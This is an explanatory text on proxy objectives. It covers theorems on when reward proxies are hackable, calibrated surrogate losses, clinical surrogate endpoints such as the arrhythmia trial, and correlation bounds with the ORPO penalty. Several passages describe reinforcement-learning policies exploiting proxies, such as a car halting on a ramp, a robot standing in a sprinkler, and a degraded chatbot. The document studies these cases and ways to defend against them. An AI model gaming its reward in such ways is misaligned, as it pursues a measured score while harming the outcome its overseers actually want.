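Safe but inexact proxies of this kind stop being safe once the robot may randomize, as the earlier example with the coin showed. The clinic's proxy D reversed no rankings among the four arrangements, but it does once the manager can draw lots on opening day. If the manager chooses the second doctor (true return 10, proxy return 5) with probability 0.7 and the locked door (0 on both) with probability 0.3, the lottery has a true return of 7 and a proxy return of 3.5. The present rota has a true return of 4 and a proxy return of 5, so it ranks above the lottery under the proxy and below it under the true objective.

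The same construction works for any two rewards that are unhackable and not trivial over all policies, lotteries included. Since no reversal exists, some policy is best on both rewards and another is worst on both. Consider lotteries that pick the best policy with some probability and the worst one otherwise. Their returns rise linearly with that probability, so every other policy matches one such lottery on R₁, with probability α, and one on R₂, with probability β. If α and β differ, the lottery with a probability halfway between them does better than the policy on one reward and worse on the other, which is a reversal. (For the rota, α is 0.4 and β is 1, so the halfway lottery is at 0.7.) So α and β must be equal for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike.

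This argument uses a draw on the first day that binds the policy forever. Policies in most of the theory instead choose afresh at every step, using only the current state, and that is a different kind of randomness. Someone in a corridor who tosses a coin once and keeps walking in that direction reaches an end, while someone who tosses a coin before each step wanders about. For policies that choose afresh, Skalse and colleagues need a longer proof. It applies to any set that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all policies whose action probabilities differ from it slightly. In outline:

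1. Around such a policy, small changes in the action probabilities can shift the visit counts a little in every direction that the environment allows.
2. The return is linear in the visit counts, so the policies with a given return under R₁ lie on a flat surface, like a contour line on an evenly sloping hillside. R₂ has flat surfaces of its own. Where two surfaces cross, a small step into the wedge between them goes uphill for R₁ and downhill for R₂, and the two policies at the ends of that step are a strict reversal. An unhackable pair must therefore have the same surfaces, rising towards the same side.
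3. Because the returns are linear, their surfaces keep the same direction everywhere. Any two policies in the set that tie under R₁ therefore also tie under R₂. Since there are no reversals either, the two rewards are equivalent.

The theorem holds for any environment with finitely many states and actions in which every state is reachable. It still applies if we consider only policies whose return is within some ε of the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because each of these sets contains an open set.

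*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves the same result differently, by comparing the directions in policy space in which each return rises fastest. If these directions differ at some policy, a small step from it can raise one return and lower the other. If they agree at every policy, the two returns rank all policies alike. The proof covers changes to both the reward and the transition probabilities.

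Queue length has its guarantee because it is exactly equivalent to waiting time, and a close approximation would not be enough. Suppose a camera counts the patients in a clinic but misses half of them, equally in every part of the building. On average its count is half the true one, and this scaling leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. A second camera that sees everyone in the main room and misses one patient in ten in the corridor is more accurate, but its count is a less safe proxy. If a policy cuts waiting in the main room by 100 patient-minutes and adds 105 in the corridor, the second camera's count improves by 100 − 94.5 = 5.5, while total waiting rises by 5.

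The proof that two reward functions must be either equivalent or hackable assumes a finite number of states, so as it stands it does not cover a queue with no upper limit on its length. Potentials cancel over a finite window even when there are infinitely many states.

### A short list of policies

A designer who chooses from a finite list of policies has more proxies available. Skalse and colleagues show that any true reward then has a proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, yet never reverses the order of two policies. Their proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which ranks the policies in the opposite order. Because returns change continuously along the way, two policies must tie before they can swap places. The reward at the first tie can serve as the proxy, since it treats as equal some policies that the true reward ranks differently but has not yet reversed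 any pair.

This gives a useful proxy only if the first tie does not include every policy. The 2022 theorem required only that at least two policies have different visit counts, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that this is not enough. The visit counts must also not all lie on a single line. For example, if three policies introduce a second doctor on opening day with probabilities 0, ½ and 1, their visit counts lie on a line, so any reward ranks them in rising order, in falling order or all equal. Any two non-trivial rewards therefore rank these policies either identically or in reverse.

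Two policies always lie on a line, so the original theorem fails for every list of two. The proof uses the wrong number of conditions that a reward must satisfy to tie all the policies. With two policies there is only one condition, equal returns, but the proof uses two. The 2026 paper calls the error minor, and the cases where the theorem fails are easy to avoid in practice because three policies chosen independently will rarely lie on a line.

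A simplification is an unhackable proxy that may turn strict preferences into ties but never breaks a tie or reverses a preference. If the rooms are truly worth 4, 2 and 1, and the kitchen is the room worth 1, a proxy that ignores the kitchen is a simplification. The eight selections of rooms all have different true values, and the proxy groups them into four tied pairs. The proxy in the first row of the table is unhackable but not a simplification, because it ranks the attic above the kitchen though the owner is indifferent between them.

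Some rewards allow only a few simplifications. Skalse and colleagues worked through a process with two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, which move it to state 0 or to state 1. It starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies and 24 ways to rank them without ties, but only 12 of those rankings can come from a reward. In one of their examples, the rewards are 0 for staying in state 0, 3 for moving from 0 to 1, 2 for moving back and 1 for staying in state 1. The four policies then have these returns:

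| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Always go to state 0 | 1 |
| Stay where you are | 1 |
| Always go to state 1 | 3 |
| Switch every time | 5 |

If the true reward for staying in state 1 is 1.2, the policies' returns are 1, 1.2, 3.3 and 5, and the table shows a simplification in which the two worst policies tie. No further simplification is possible, because in this process any reward that ties three policies ties all four. The paper also claims that a non-trivial simplification exists whenever all the policies on a list have different returns, but this is false for a list of two, where the only possible tie is trivial.

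Some infinite sets of policies also allow an unhackable proxy. If the manager may choose by lottery among the rota, the appointments and the second doctor, but never the locked door, proxy D stays unhackable because every such lottery has a proxy return of 5.

### Is the definition too strict?

Almost every proxy fails this standard, because it only has to reverse the true ranking of one pair of policies, however small the loss and however unlikely a learner is to compare the two. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. They give the example of a robot trained to wash dishes that could, in principle, solve climate change. It would receive no reward for the dishes, although its owner would value the result highly. The dishwashing reward is therefore formally hackable, but training on it is very unlikely to produce that policy, and missing it would harm nobody.

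Their main reason for the strict definition is that nobody can predict which policies will come up during training, and better optimization can bring sudden changes. In one case they cite, a program controlling a simulated running animal learned to do cartwheels, and its score rose so far beyond earlier results that it broke the simulator. A guarantee limited to the policies a designer expects would not have covered the cartwheels. They add that simple policies with a low proxy return and a high true return matter because a learner finds them early. The designer may come to trust the proxy while both returns are rising, and then see the true return fall.

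This is a good reason to want a guarantee that covers all policies, but a proxy without one may still work well. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They cite a study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built imperfect proxies by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. Training did not lead to reward hacking in the other four. If the theorem applies to those environments, the proxies there were hackable too, unless they happened to be equivalent to the true reward.

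Later work mostly narrows the comparison. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) keeps the 2022 definition but applies it only to the policies a language model passes through in training. A program called a verifier accepts or rejects the model's answers. The proxy is the share of answers it accepts, and the true reward is the share that are both accepted and correct. Suppose the proxy rises from 50 to 80 percent, while wrongly accepted answers rise from 5 to 20 percent of the total. A quarter of accepted answers are now wrong, up from a tenth, but the true reward has risen from 45 to 60 percent, so this is not reward hacking. It would be reward hacking if the true reward fell while the proxy rose.

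Laidlaw and colleagues' definition compares only the proxy's best policy with a base policy, so it does not count reversals among other policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that the rewards its method produces are not hackable. Under the strict definition, that could be proved only if the repaired reward were exactly equivalent to the true one. However, the proof applies only to a learner that finds the best policy, an assumption that Skalse and colleagues wanted to avoid.

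They suggest two relaxations. One ignores reversals in which the true returns differ by less than some ε. The other counts how many pairs of policies are in the wrong order, which requires an assumption about how likely a learner is to encounter each policy. Another option is to measure the distance between rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a distance that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike.

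The corridor camera shows why such measures are needed. It fails the strict test because of a policy that loses 5 patient-minutes, and it would fail just the same if the loss were 5,000. A manager deciding whether to use the camera needs to know how large the loss can get.

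## Proofs for substitute measures in classification and in clinical trials

Statisticians have worked out exactly how large the loss can get for one widely used kind of proxy in classification, the task of sorting cases into groups. Suppose the clinic wants a program that predicts from a patient's measurements x whether the patient needs a hospital (y = +1) or not (y = −1). The program calculates a score f(x) and predicts +1 if the score is above zero and −1 otherwise. The true objective is to make as few errors as possible.

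For many families of programs, finding the one that makes the fewest errors is computationally intractable. A small change in the scores usually changes no prediction, so the error count rarely shows which way to adjust them. Engineers therefore minimize a penalty φ(m) on the margin m = y · f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), and AdaBoost uses the exponential loss, e^(−m). Both are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never runs below it. If the scores are also linear in the program's adjustable parameters, a search that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck above the minimum.

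### Calibrated losses

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, asked when minimizing such a penalty also minimizes errors. Take a group of patients with identical measurements, a share η of whom need a hospital. If the program gives them the score α, their average penalty is

C(α) = η · φ(α) + (1 − η) · φ(−α).

The better prediction is +1 if η is above ½ and −1 if it is below. A loss is classification-calibrated if, for every η other than ½, the lowest penalty attainable with a score of zero or the wrong sign is higher than the lowest attainable with any score.

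A convex loss φ is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. Near zero, C(α) changes by about φ′(0) · (2η − 1) · α, so it falls as the score moves towards the right class. Convexity then rules out a lower point on the other side of zero. The hinge loss meets both conditions because its corner is at m = 1 and its slope at zero is −1.

An otherwise reasonable loss can fail if it has a corner at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2m) for margins up to zero and e^(−m) above. It is strictly convex and always falls as the margin grows, but its slope at zero is −2 on the left and −1 on the right. Suppose 60 percent of a group need a hospital. Raising their score from zero by a small δ changes the average loss by about −0.6δ + 0.4 · 2δ = +0.2δ, and lowering it by δ adds about 0.8δ. The best score is therefore zero, so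 the program predicts −1 and is wrong about 60 percent of the group. The best score is zero whenever the share η who need a hospital is between ⅓ and ⅔.

### From excess penalty to excess errors

Let R(f) be the error rate of a predictor and R* the lowest rate that any predictor could reach. R* is usually above zero because patients with the same measurements can have different needs. Let Rφ(f) and Rφ* be the corresponding average penalties. Bartlett and colleagues prove that

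ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ Rφ(f) − Rφ*,

where, for a convex calibrated loss, ψ(θ) is φ(0) minus the lowest value of C(α) at η = (1 + θ)/2.

The hinge loss shows where this comes from. If 70 percent of a group need a hospital, the average penalty for scores between −1 and 1 is

0.7(1 − α) + 0.3(1 + α) = 1 − 0.4α.

The average hinge loss has a minimum of 0.6, at α = 1. A program that predicts −1 has a score of zero or less, so its average hinge loss is at least 1, an excess of at least 0.4. Its error rate is 70 percent, compared with 30 percent for the right prediction, so its excess error is also 0.4. For any η, the excess error from a wrong prediction and the smallest possible excess hinge loss are both |2η − 1|. Averaged over all groups, the excess error can never be larger than the excess hinge loss, so ψ(θ) = θ.

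| Loss | φ(m) | ψ(θ) | Largest excess error rate when the excess penalty is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | θ | 0.010 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − m)² | θ² | 0.100 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.141 |

These bounds cannot be improved without further assumptions, because for every θ some population comes arbitrarily close to the limit. *Statistical Consistency of Finite-dimensional Unregularized Linear Classification* (2012) gives simpler upper limits for an excess penalty of r: 2√r for the exponential loss and 4√r for the logistic loss. The table does not prove that the hinge loss is the best to train with, since an excess of 0.01 may be easier to reach with another loss. The bounds for the curved losses also improve when few patients have an η near ½.

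In the terms used earlier for rewards, this is bounded regret, and it allows strict reversals. In the group of which 70 percent need a hospital, a score of 3 gives an average hinge loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and 30 percent errors. A score of −0.1 gives a lower loss, 1.04, but 70 percent errors. Hinge loss and error rate are therefore a hackable pair by the standard of Skalse and colleagues. But the regret must shrink to zero as the penalty approaches its minimum, so thorough optimization is safe even though a partial improvement may not be. The guarantee applies to the average penalty over the whole population, so minimizing the penalty on a small training sample can still produce a poor predictor.

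### Programs that cannot give every score

The theorem compares a predictor with the best of all functions from measurements to scores, which can score each group of patients independently. Real programs choose from a restricted set of functions, in which changing the scores for one group usually changes the scores for the others.

Suppose the score must be a multiple of a single measurement, f(x) = a · x. Six patients in ten have x = 1 and need a hospital, and the other four have x = 3 and do not. If a is positive, the program sends everyone to hospital and misclassifies 40 percent of them. If a is negative, it sends nobody and misclassifies 60 percent. The average hinge loss is 1 at a = 0, higher for every positive a, and lowest at a = −⅓, where it is 0.8. Minimizing the hinge loss therefore selects the worse of the two predictions, even though the loss is calibrated, because the patients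 with x = 3 have a larger effect on it. An unrestricted program could score the two groups +1 and −1 and make no errors.

*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) points out that consistency over all functions gives no information about a typical restricted set of functions. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) adds that consistency concerns limits, so it gives no guarantee for the approximate minimizers that programs learn from finite samples. Both works instead use H-consistency bounds, where H is the hypothesis set, the functions the program may choose from. Such a bound limits how far a predictor's error rate can be above the lowest in H, given how far its penalty is above the lowest in H.

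A program that can give any score between −½ and ½, but no others, shows the benefit. Suppose patients with the same measurements always have the same needs. Even at its best, the program then has an average hinge loss of ½, while an unrestricted one could reach zero, so the 2006 inequality guarantees only an error rate of at most 50 percent. But a wrong prediction has a hinge loss at least ½ higher than the best score in the allowed range. The excess error is therefore at most twice the excess hinge loss measured within the set, and a program that reaches the set's minimum makes no errors.

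When the set H ties different patients' scores together, the bound also contains a minimizability gap for each of the two measures. This gap is the lowest average that a single function in H can reach, minus the average from picking the best function in H separately for each x. With f(x) = a · x, the gap is 0.8 for the hinge loss and 0.4 for errors. Even after perfect minimization of the hinge loss, the bound allows 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 of excess error, and the actual excess is 0.2. The bound shows the designer that there may be a problem, but it does not fix the loss. *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) calls such bounds strictly stronger than consistency over all functions, and seeks smooth losses whose bounds are linear, like that of the hinge loss.

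### Substitutes for survival

Developers of a classifier know the right answers for their test cases, so they can count its errors after training. Doctors testing whether a drug reduces deaths may have to follow thousands of patients for years, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which changes sooner or in more patients.

Statisticians and doctors used to justify a surrogate mainly by its correlation with the outcome and a plausible biological story. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition. A measurement is a surrogate for a set of treatments if a test of whether they differ in their effect on it is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the true endpoint. To make this practical, he required that

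λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S),

where λ is the death rate at time t among patients still alive, S is the history of the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment. Once a doctor knows the history of the surrogate, learning which drug the patient took must not change the estimated risk. The surrogate must also predict death, and its response to treatment must not consist of changes whose effects on average risk cancel out.

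Prentice illustrates the criterion with breast cancer screening, where a diagnosis of advanced cancer might stand in for death from the disease. Suppose that 30 percent of women with that diagnosis die of breast cancer and 1 percent of the others do, whether or not they attended screening. If screening cuts advanced diagnoses from 40 to 20 per 1,000 women, breast cancer deaths fall from 21.6 to 15.8 per 1,000. The calculation works only because screening doesn't change either death rate. "Advanced" therefore has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis have almost no risk of dying of the disease, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with the diagnosis have the same risk.

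Whether a measure meets the criterion depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a suitable surrogate for heart disease in a comparison of blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol. Prentice himself was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea of surrogates. He cited a large trial in which patients smoked less and their blood pressure and cholesterol improved, without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

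Later writers largely share his doubts. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that the criterion is hard to verify and is equivalent to Prentice's definition only when both endpoints are binary. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard.

### The arrhythmia trial

After a heart attack, patients with many premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether they also prevent deaths. According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (2023), evidence that the drugs suppressed these beats had already led to their approval.

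The investigators first gave each patient one or more of three drugs to find one that suppressed the premature beats. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients and found such a drug for 1,727 of them. Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to continue the drug or take a placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients taking them, 56 had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0 percent). The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reports the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

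The drugs had at first suppressed the beats, the surrogate measure, in every patient who entered the comparison, so a failure to suppress them does not explain the extra deaths. Two thirds of all the deaths were from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The result applies to patients with no symptoms or mild ones, and the investigators did not know the mechanism. They continued with the third drug, moricizine, in a second trial that tried to enrol patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

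### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, call this pattern the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They show that this can happen even when the surrogate meets the criteria statisticians had previously proposed. Many writers also use the term when the surrogate merely correlates with the outcome. The paradox can arise in several ways.

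The treatment may affect the outcome directly, bypassing the surrogate. Suppose half of all patients have frequent premature beats, and 6 percent of those patients die, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Overall, 4 percent die. A drug that reduces the share with frequent premature beats from half to a fifth of patients should cut deaths to 2.8 percent. If it also kills 3 percent of all patients in some other way, the death rate rises to 5.8 percent. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022) notes that when such toxicity is fixed, larger improvements in the surrogate still predict better survival. If the toxicity grows in step with the benefit, larger improvements may bring no gain in survival.

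Confounding, in which the surrogate and the outcome share a cause, can produce the same result. Suppose half the patients are robust and half are frail, and a marker is high in 80 percent of the robust patients and 20 percent of the frail ones. Raising the marker lowers survival by 5 points in both groups, from 95 to 90 percent in robust patients and from 60 to 55 percent in frail ones. Yet 83 percent of patients with a high marker survive, compared with 67 percent of those with a low one, because most patients with a high marker are robust. A drug that raises everyone's marker reduces overall survival from 75 to 72.5 percent.

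The paradox can also arise without either of these problems, because the patients in whom a drug raises the marker may not be the ones who benefit from a higher level. Suppose that, in a group of 100, a drug raises a marker in 60 people who would survive anyway, lowers it in 20 who need a high level to live, and leaves it unchanged in the other 20, who would also survive anyway. The drug raises the marker on average, and a high marker improves average survival because it saves the 20 who need it. But the drug lowers the marker in those 20, so they die. This explanation is less likely in the arrhythmia trial, since the drugs had at first suppressed the beats in every patient.

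A trial that recorded both the surrogate and survival would reveal a violation of Prentice's criterion in all three examples. With the confounded marker, for example, 83 percent of untreated patients with a high level survive, but only 72.5 percent of treated ones do. But the criterion can also hold by accident. If the drug also raised survival by 10.5 percentage points in some other way, both figures would be 83 percent, although raising the marker would still be harmful. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that, in general, meeting the criteria does not establish a causal link, because comparing patients who have the same surrogate value is different from setting that value by experiment.

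The criterion also does not guarantee that a treatment moves the marker and the true outcome in the same direction. Suppose a patient's chance of survival is 50 percent at marker level 0, 90 percent at level 1 and 92 percent at level 3, whatever the treatment. Without the drug, everyone is at level 1; with it, half are at level 0 and half at level 3. The drug raises the average level from 1 to 1.5 but lowers survival from 90 to 71 percent. Prentice's definition requires only a valid test of whether the treatments differ, and in this example they do differ.

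Other statisticians have tried to base the definition on causal effects. One approach, which *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024) summarizes, requires that a treatment affect the outcome only in patients whose surrogate it also affects. Checking this directly would require observing the same patient both with and without the treatment. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) instead gives conditions that rule out the paradox and can be tested because they involve only observed data.

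### A function, a causal claim and an accounting fact

If the arrival rate is fixed, the clinic's head count automatically satisfies a version of Prentice's criterion. Little's law gives W = L/λ, so once the manager knows the average number present, she learns nothing more about the average stay from knowing which policy produced it. Turning patients away corresponds to a drug's direct effect, since it changes the relation between the count and the stay. In the clinic the relation follows from arithmetic, whereas in medicine it depends on what each drug does in the body. Without timing any patients, the manager can check that the identity holds by making sure her records are complete, and that arrival rates are equal by counting arrivals under each policy.

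Calibration is a property of the function φ, and anyone can verify it by examining the slope at zero. It holds for every population of patients, so no data could refute it. Data are needed to find out whether the trained program comes close to the lowest possible penalty, which is usually unknown, and whether its set of functions is rich enough. But the developers have labelled cases, so they can skip both questions and count the program's errors on cases it has not seen. They need the proxy because errors, though easy to count, are hard to minimize.

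Prentice's criterion is usually a claim about causes, and data can contradict it more easily than confirm it. He suggests fitting a model of death rates to patients whose surrogates and outcomes are known, then testing whether treatment still makes a difference after accounting for the surrogate. A small trial may miss such a difference, and he says biological arguments would typically be needed too. The data also come from treatments already tested, so applying the result to a new drug assumes that it works in a similar way. A trial of the new drug long enough to test the criterion directly would also measure the drug's effect on survival, so doctors would no longer need the surrogate.

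## Guarantees for proxies that are only approximately right

With a calibrated loss, a small excess penalty guarantees a small excess error rate. Rewards have a similar guarantee. A proxy that is not exactly equivalent to the true reward always reverses the order of some policies, but if it is close to the true reward in every state, those policies differ little in true reward.

### When the error is small everywhere

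Suppose the proxy R̃ and the true reward R never differ by more than ε, whatever the state and action. A policy's visit counts add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so its proxy return J̃ and its true return J differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Let π* be the policy with the highest true return and π̃ the policy with the highest proxy return. The regret is

J(π*) − J(π̃) = [J(π*) − J̃(π*)] + [J̃(π*) − J̃(π̃)] + [J̃(π̃) − J(π̃)].

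The outer brackets are at most ε/(1 − γ) each. The middle one is at most zero, because no policy has a higher proxy return than π̃. Therefore

regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the regret is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 100, so the regret is at most 2% of that range. This bound cannot be lowered. If one policy earns a true reward of 0.51 at every step, another earns 0.49, and the proxy gives both 0.50, a learner may pick the worse one and lose 0.02 × 100 = 2.

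The guarantee also covers a learner that stops early. If its policy's proxy return is δ below the best, the middle bracket is at most δ, so the regret is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) + δ. By the same argument, switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return by more than 2ε/(1 − γ).

A manager could apply this bound to the camera that misses one patient in ten in the clinic's corridor. If the corridor never holds more than 10 people, the count is at most 1 too low. Adding ½ to every count changes no ranking and brings the error within ½ either way. Over a fixed day of 600 minutes without discounting, 600 replaces 1/(1 − γ), so minimizing the camera's count gives a total at most 2 × ½ × 600 = 600 patient-minutes above the lowest achievable. She can also rescale the proxy or add a potential before measuring the error. Doubling the count of the camera that misses half of all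 patients, for example, removes its error.

This bound is weak because ε is the largest error anywhere, including in states that no sensible policy would visit. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.5 in a single state raises the limit to 100, the whole range of returns. Laidlaw and colleagues object that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount in certain states.

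### Why correlation is a weaker condition

Designers more often know only that a proxy has agreed with the true reward on average. A correlation between the two weights each state by how often existing behaviour visits it, so a large error in a rarely visited state hardly affects the correlation.

Suppose the proxy equals the true reward in 9,999 of every 10,000 steps, with both at +1 in half of those steps and −1 in the other half. In the remaining step, a car stands still on a ramp, the true reward is −1 and the proxy is 2. The correlation between the two rewards over these steps is 0.99955. Yet a policy that keeps the car on the ramp forever gets the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward at every step. The uniform bound doesn't rule this out, because the largest error is 3 and the true reward ranges from −1 to 1.

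Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether learning programs exploit such gaps. They built nine proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars among human drivers, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies had the right goals but the wrong weights. Others replaced a goal with a related one, for example by rewarding high average speed instead of short commutes. One measured speed only near where a ramp joins a highway.

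They then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, with the largest having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, suddenly in four of those cases. When the proxy was average speed, small networks let a self-driving car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp. In the epidemic, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the proxy did not account for the political backlash against restrictions that come before people see any sign of infection.

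To check whether the proxies were just bad, Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 simulated runs. They did this for a policy from the first 1 percent of training and for the one with the highest proxy reward. In most cases, the correlation was clearly positive for both policies, though lower for the trained one, and reward hacking still occurred. But proxies with a very high correlation did not lead to hacking, and those with a negative correlation led to the most hacking.

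In the four environments Pan and colleagues checked, average speed on the merging highway was the only proxy that correlated negatively with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation on the same task, but they measured it over individual moments of human-like driving, whereas Pan and colleagues used whole runs of learned policies. A correlation between two rewards therefore means little unless we know whose behaviour it was measured on.

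### A lower bound from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues build this into their definition. Let μ(s, a) be a policy's visit counts, again multiplied by 1 − γ so that they add up to 1. Let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy over the base policy's visits. The standardized true reward is

Z = (R − the base policy's average R)/σ,

and Z̃ is the same for the proxy. Over the base policy's visits, both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The proxy is r-correlated if the average of Z · Z̃ over those visits is r, and r is positive.

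The average of Z over the visits of a new policy π is π's true gain g over the base policy, in standard deviations. The average of Z̃ over the same visits is π's proxy gain g̃. A lower bound on g follows in five steps.

1. Split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a residual: Z̃ = rZ + U.
2. Over the base policy's visits, U has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 + r² − 2r · r = 1 − r².
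3. Averaging over the new policy's visits gives g̃ = r · g + Σ μ_π U. Since U averages zero over the base policy's visits, the last term equals Σ (μ_π − μ_base) U.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of one sum of squares times the square root of the other. Multiplying and dividing each term by √μ_base therefore gives Σ (μ_π − μ_base) U ≤ √(Σ μ_base U²) · √(Σ (μ_π − μ_base)²/μ_base).
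5. The sum under the first root is 1 − r². The sum under the second is the chi-squared divergence χ², which measures how far the new policy's visits lie from the base policy's. Therefore

g ≥ [g̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)] / r.

If the new policy keeps only a fraction f of the base policy's visits and makes each of them 1/f times as often, then χ² = 1/f − 1. Keeping half of the visits gives χ² = 1, and keeping a tenth gives χ² = 9. If the new policy does something that the base policy never does, χ² is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

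Suppose r = 0.9 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − √0.19)/0.9 ≈ 0.63 standard deviations. If χ² = 9, the lower bound is (1 − √1.71)/0.9 ≈ −0.34, so the true reward may have fallen. For this r and proxy gain, the bound guarantees an improvement only while χ² is below about 5.3.

In the ramp example, the policy raises the frequency of one kind of step from 1 in 10,000 to 100%, so χ² is 9,999. The proxy gain is 2.0, and since 1 − r² is 0.0009, the square root of χ²(1 − r²) is 3.0. Under the bound, the true reward can therefore fall by as much as 1.0, and it does.

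The largest gain that the bound can guarantee is smaller when the proxy is poorly correlated, despite the division by r. By the same inequality, g̃ cannot exceed √χ², so the bound can guarantee at most 0.63√χ² for r = 0.9 and 0.15√χ² for r = 0.3.

The bound sometimes guarantees no gain. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves on the base policy in both proxy and true reward, yet the bound is not above zero for any policy. The bound is exactly zero for the base policy, so someone who maximizes it can always keep that policy. In theory this prevents reward hacking, but it may also prevent any progress.

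### Penalizing unfamiliar behaviour

For a fixed r, maximizing the bound is the same as maximizing

J̃(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²),

where J̃ is now the average proxy reward per step. A better proxy needs a smaller penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues call their training method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO, "occupancy" being another word for visit counts.

Realistic tasks have too many states to tabulate the counts, so ORPO estimates them. In each round it runs both policies and trains a second neural network, the discriminator, to predict which policy produced a given state and action. The discriminator's output approximates the logarithm of the ratio μ_π/μ_base. ORPO subtracts a penalty proportional to that ratio from the proxy reward, then updates the policy with a standard learning algorithm.

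Companies that train chatbots on a learned reward commonly use a different penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new model's responses and the old one's. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one, whereas χ² averages the ratio minus 1. A response that has become 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the KL average and 999 in the χ² average, so χ² deters such large increases much more strongly.

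The KL penalty also compares actions, not the states they lead to. This makes no difference for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, because the model does not influence the prompt. In longer tasks, small changes in action can add up. If a controller gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time, its actions stay close to the base policy's while the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad class of penalties on actions, including KL, can't rule out a drop in the true reward.

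This may also explain an earlier result from Pan and colleagues, who tried to detect reward hacking by measuring how far a policy's actions were from those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they tabulated scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tests in which random guessing gives 50 percent.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO on five tasks. One was their merging highway, with human-like driving as the base policy. In three others, the base policy and the proxy were as follows:

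- In the epidemic, the base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written rules and real government strategies, and the proxy leaves out political cost.
- For insulin, it imitates a standard controller, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health. (Pan and colleagues had used health risk as the proxy and cost as the true reward.)
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear watered. The base policy was trained on the true reward and then made to act at random 10 percent of the time.

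The fifth task was training a small chatbot. A reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with the highway and insulin figures in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on the true reward |
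|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The χ² penalty on visit counts improved on the base policy in every task. Its improvement was about 85 percent of that from training on the true reward in the highway and insulin tasks, but only 11 percent in the epidemic task. Penalizing changes in only the states, not the actions, did slightly better in the epidemic task, at −10.68.

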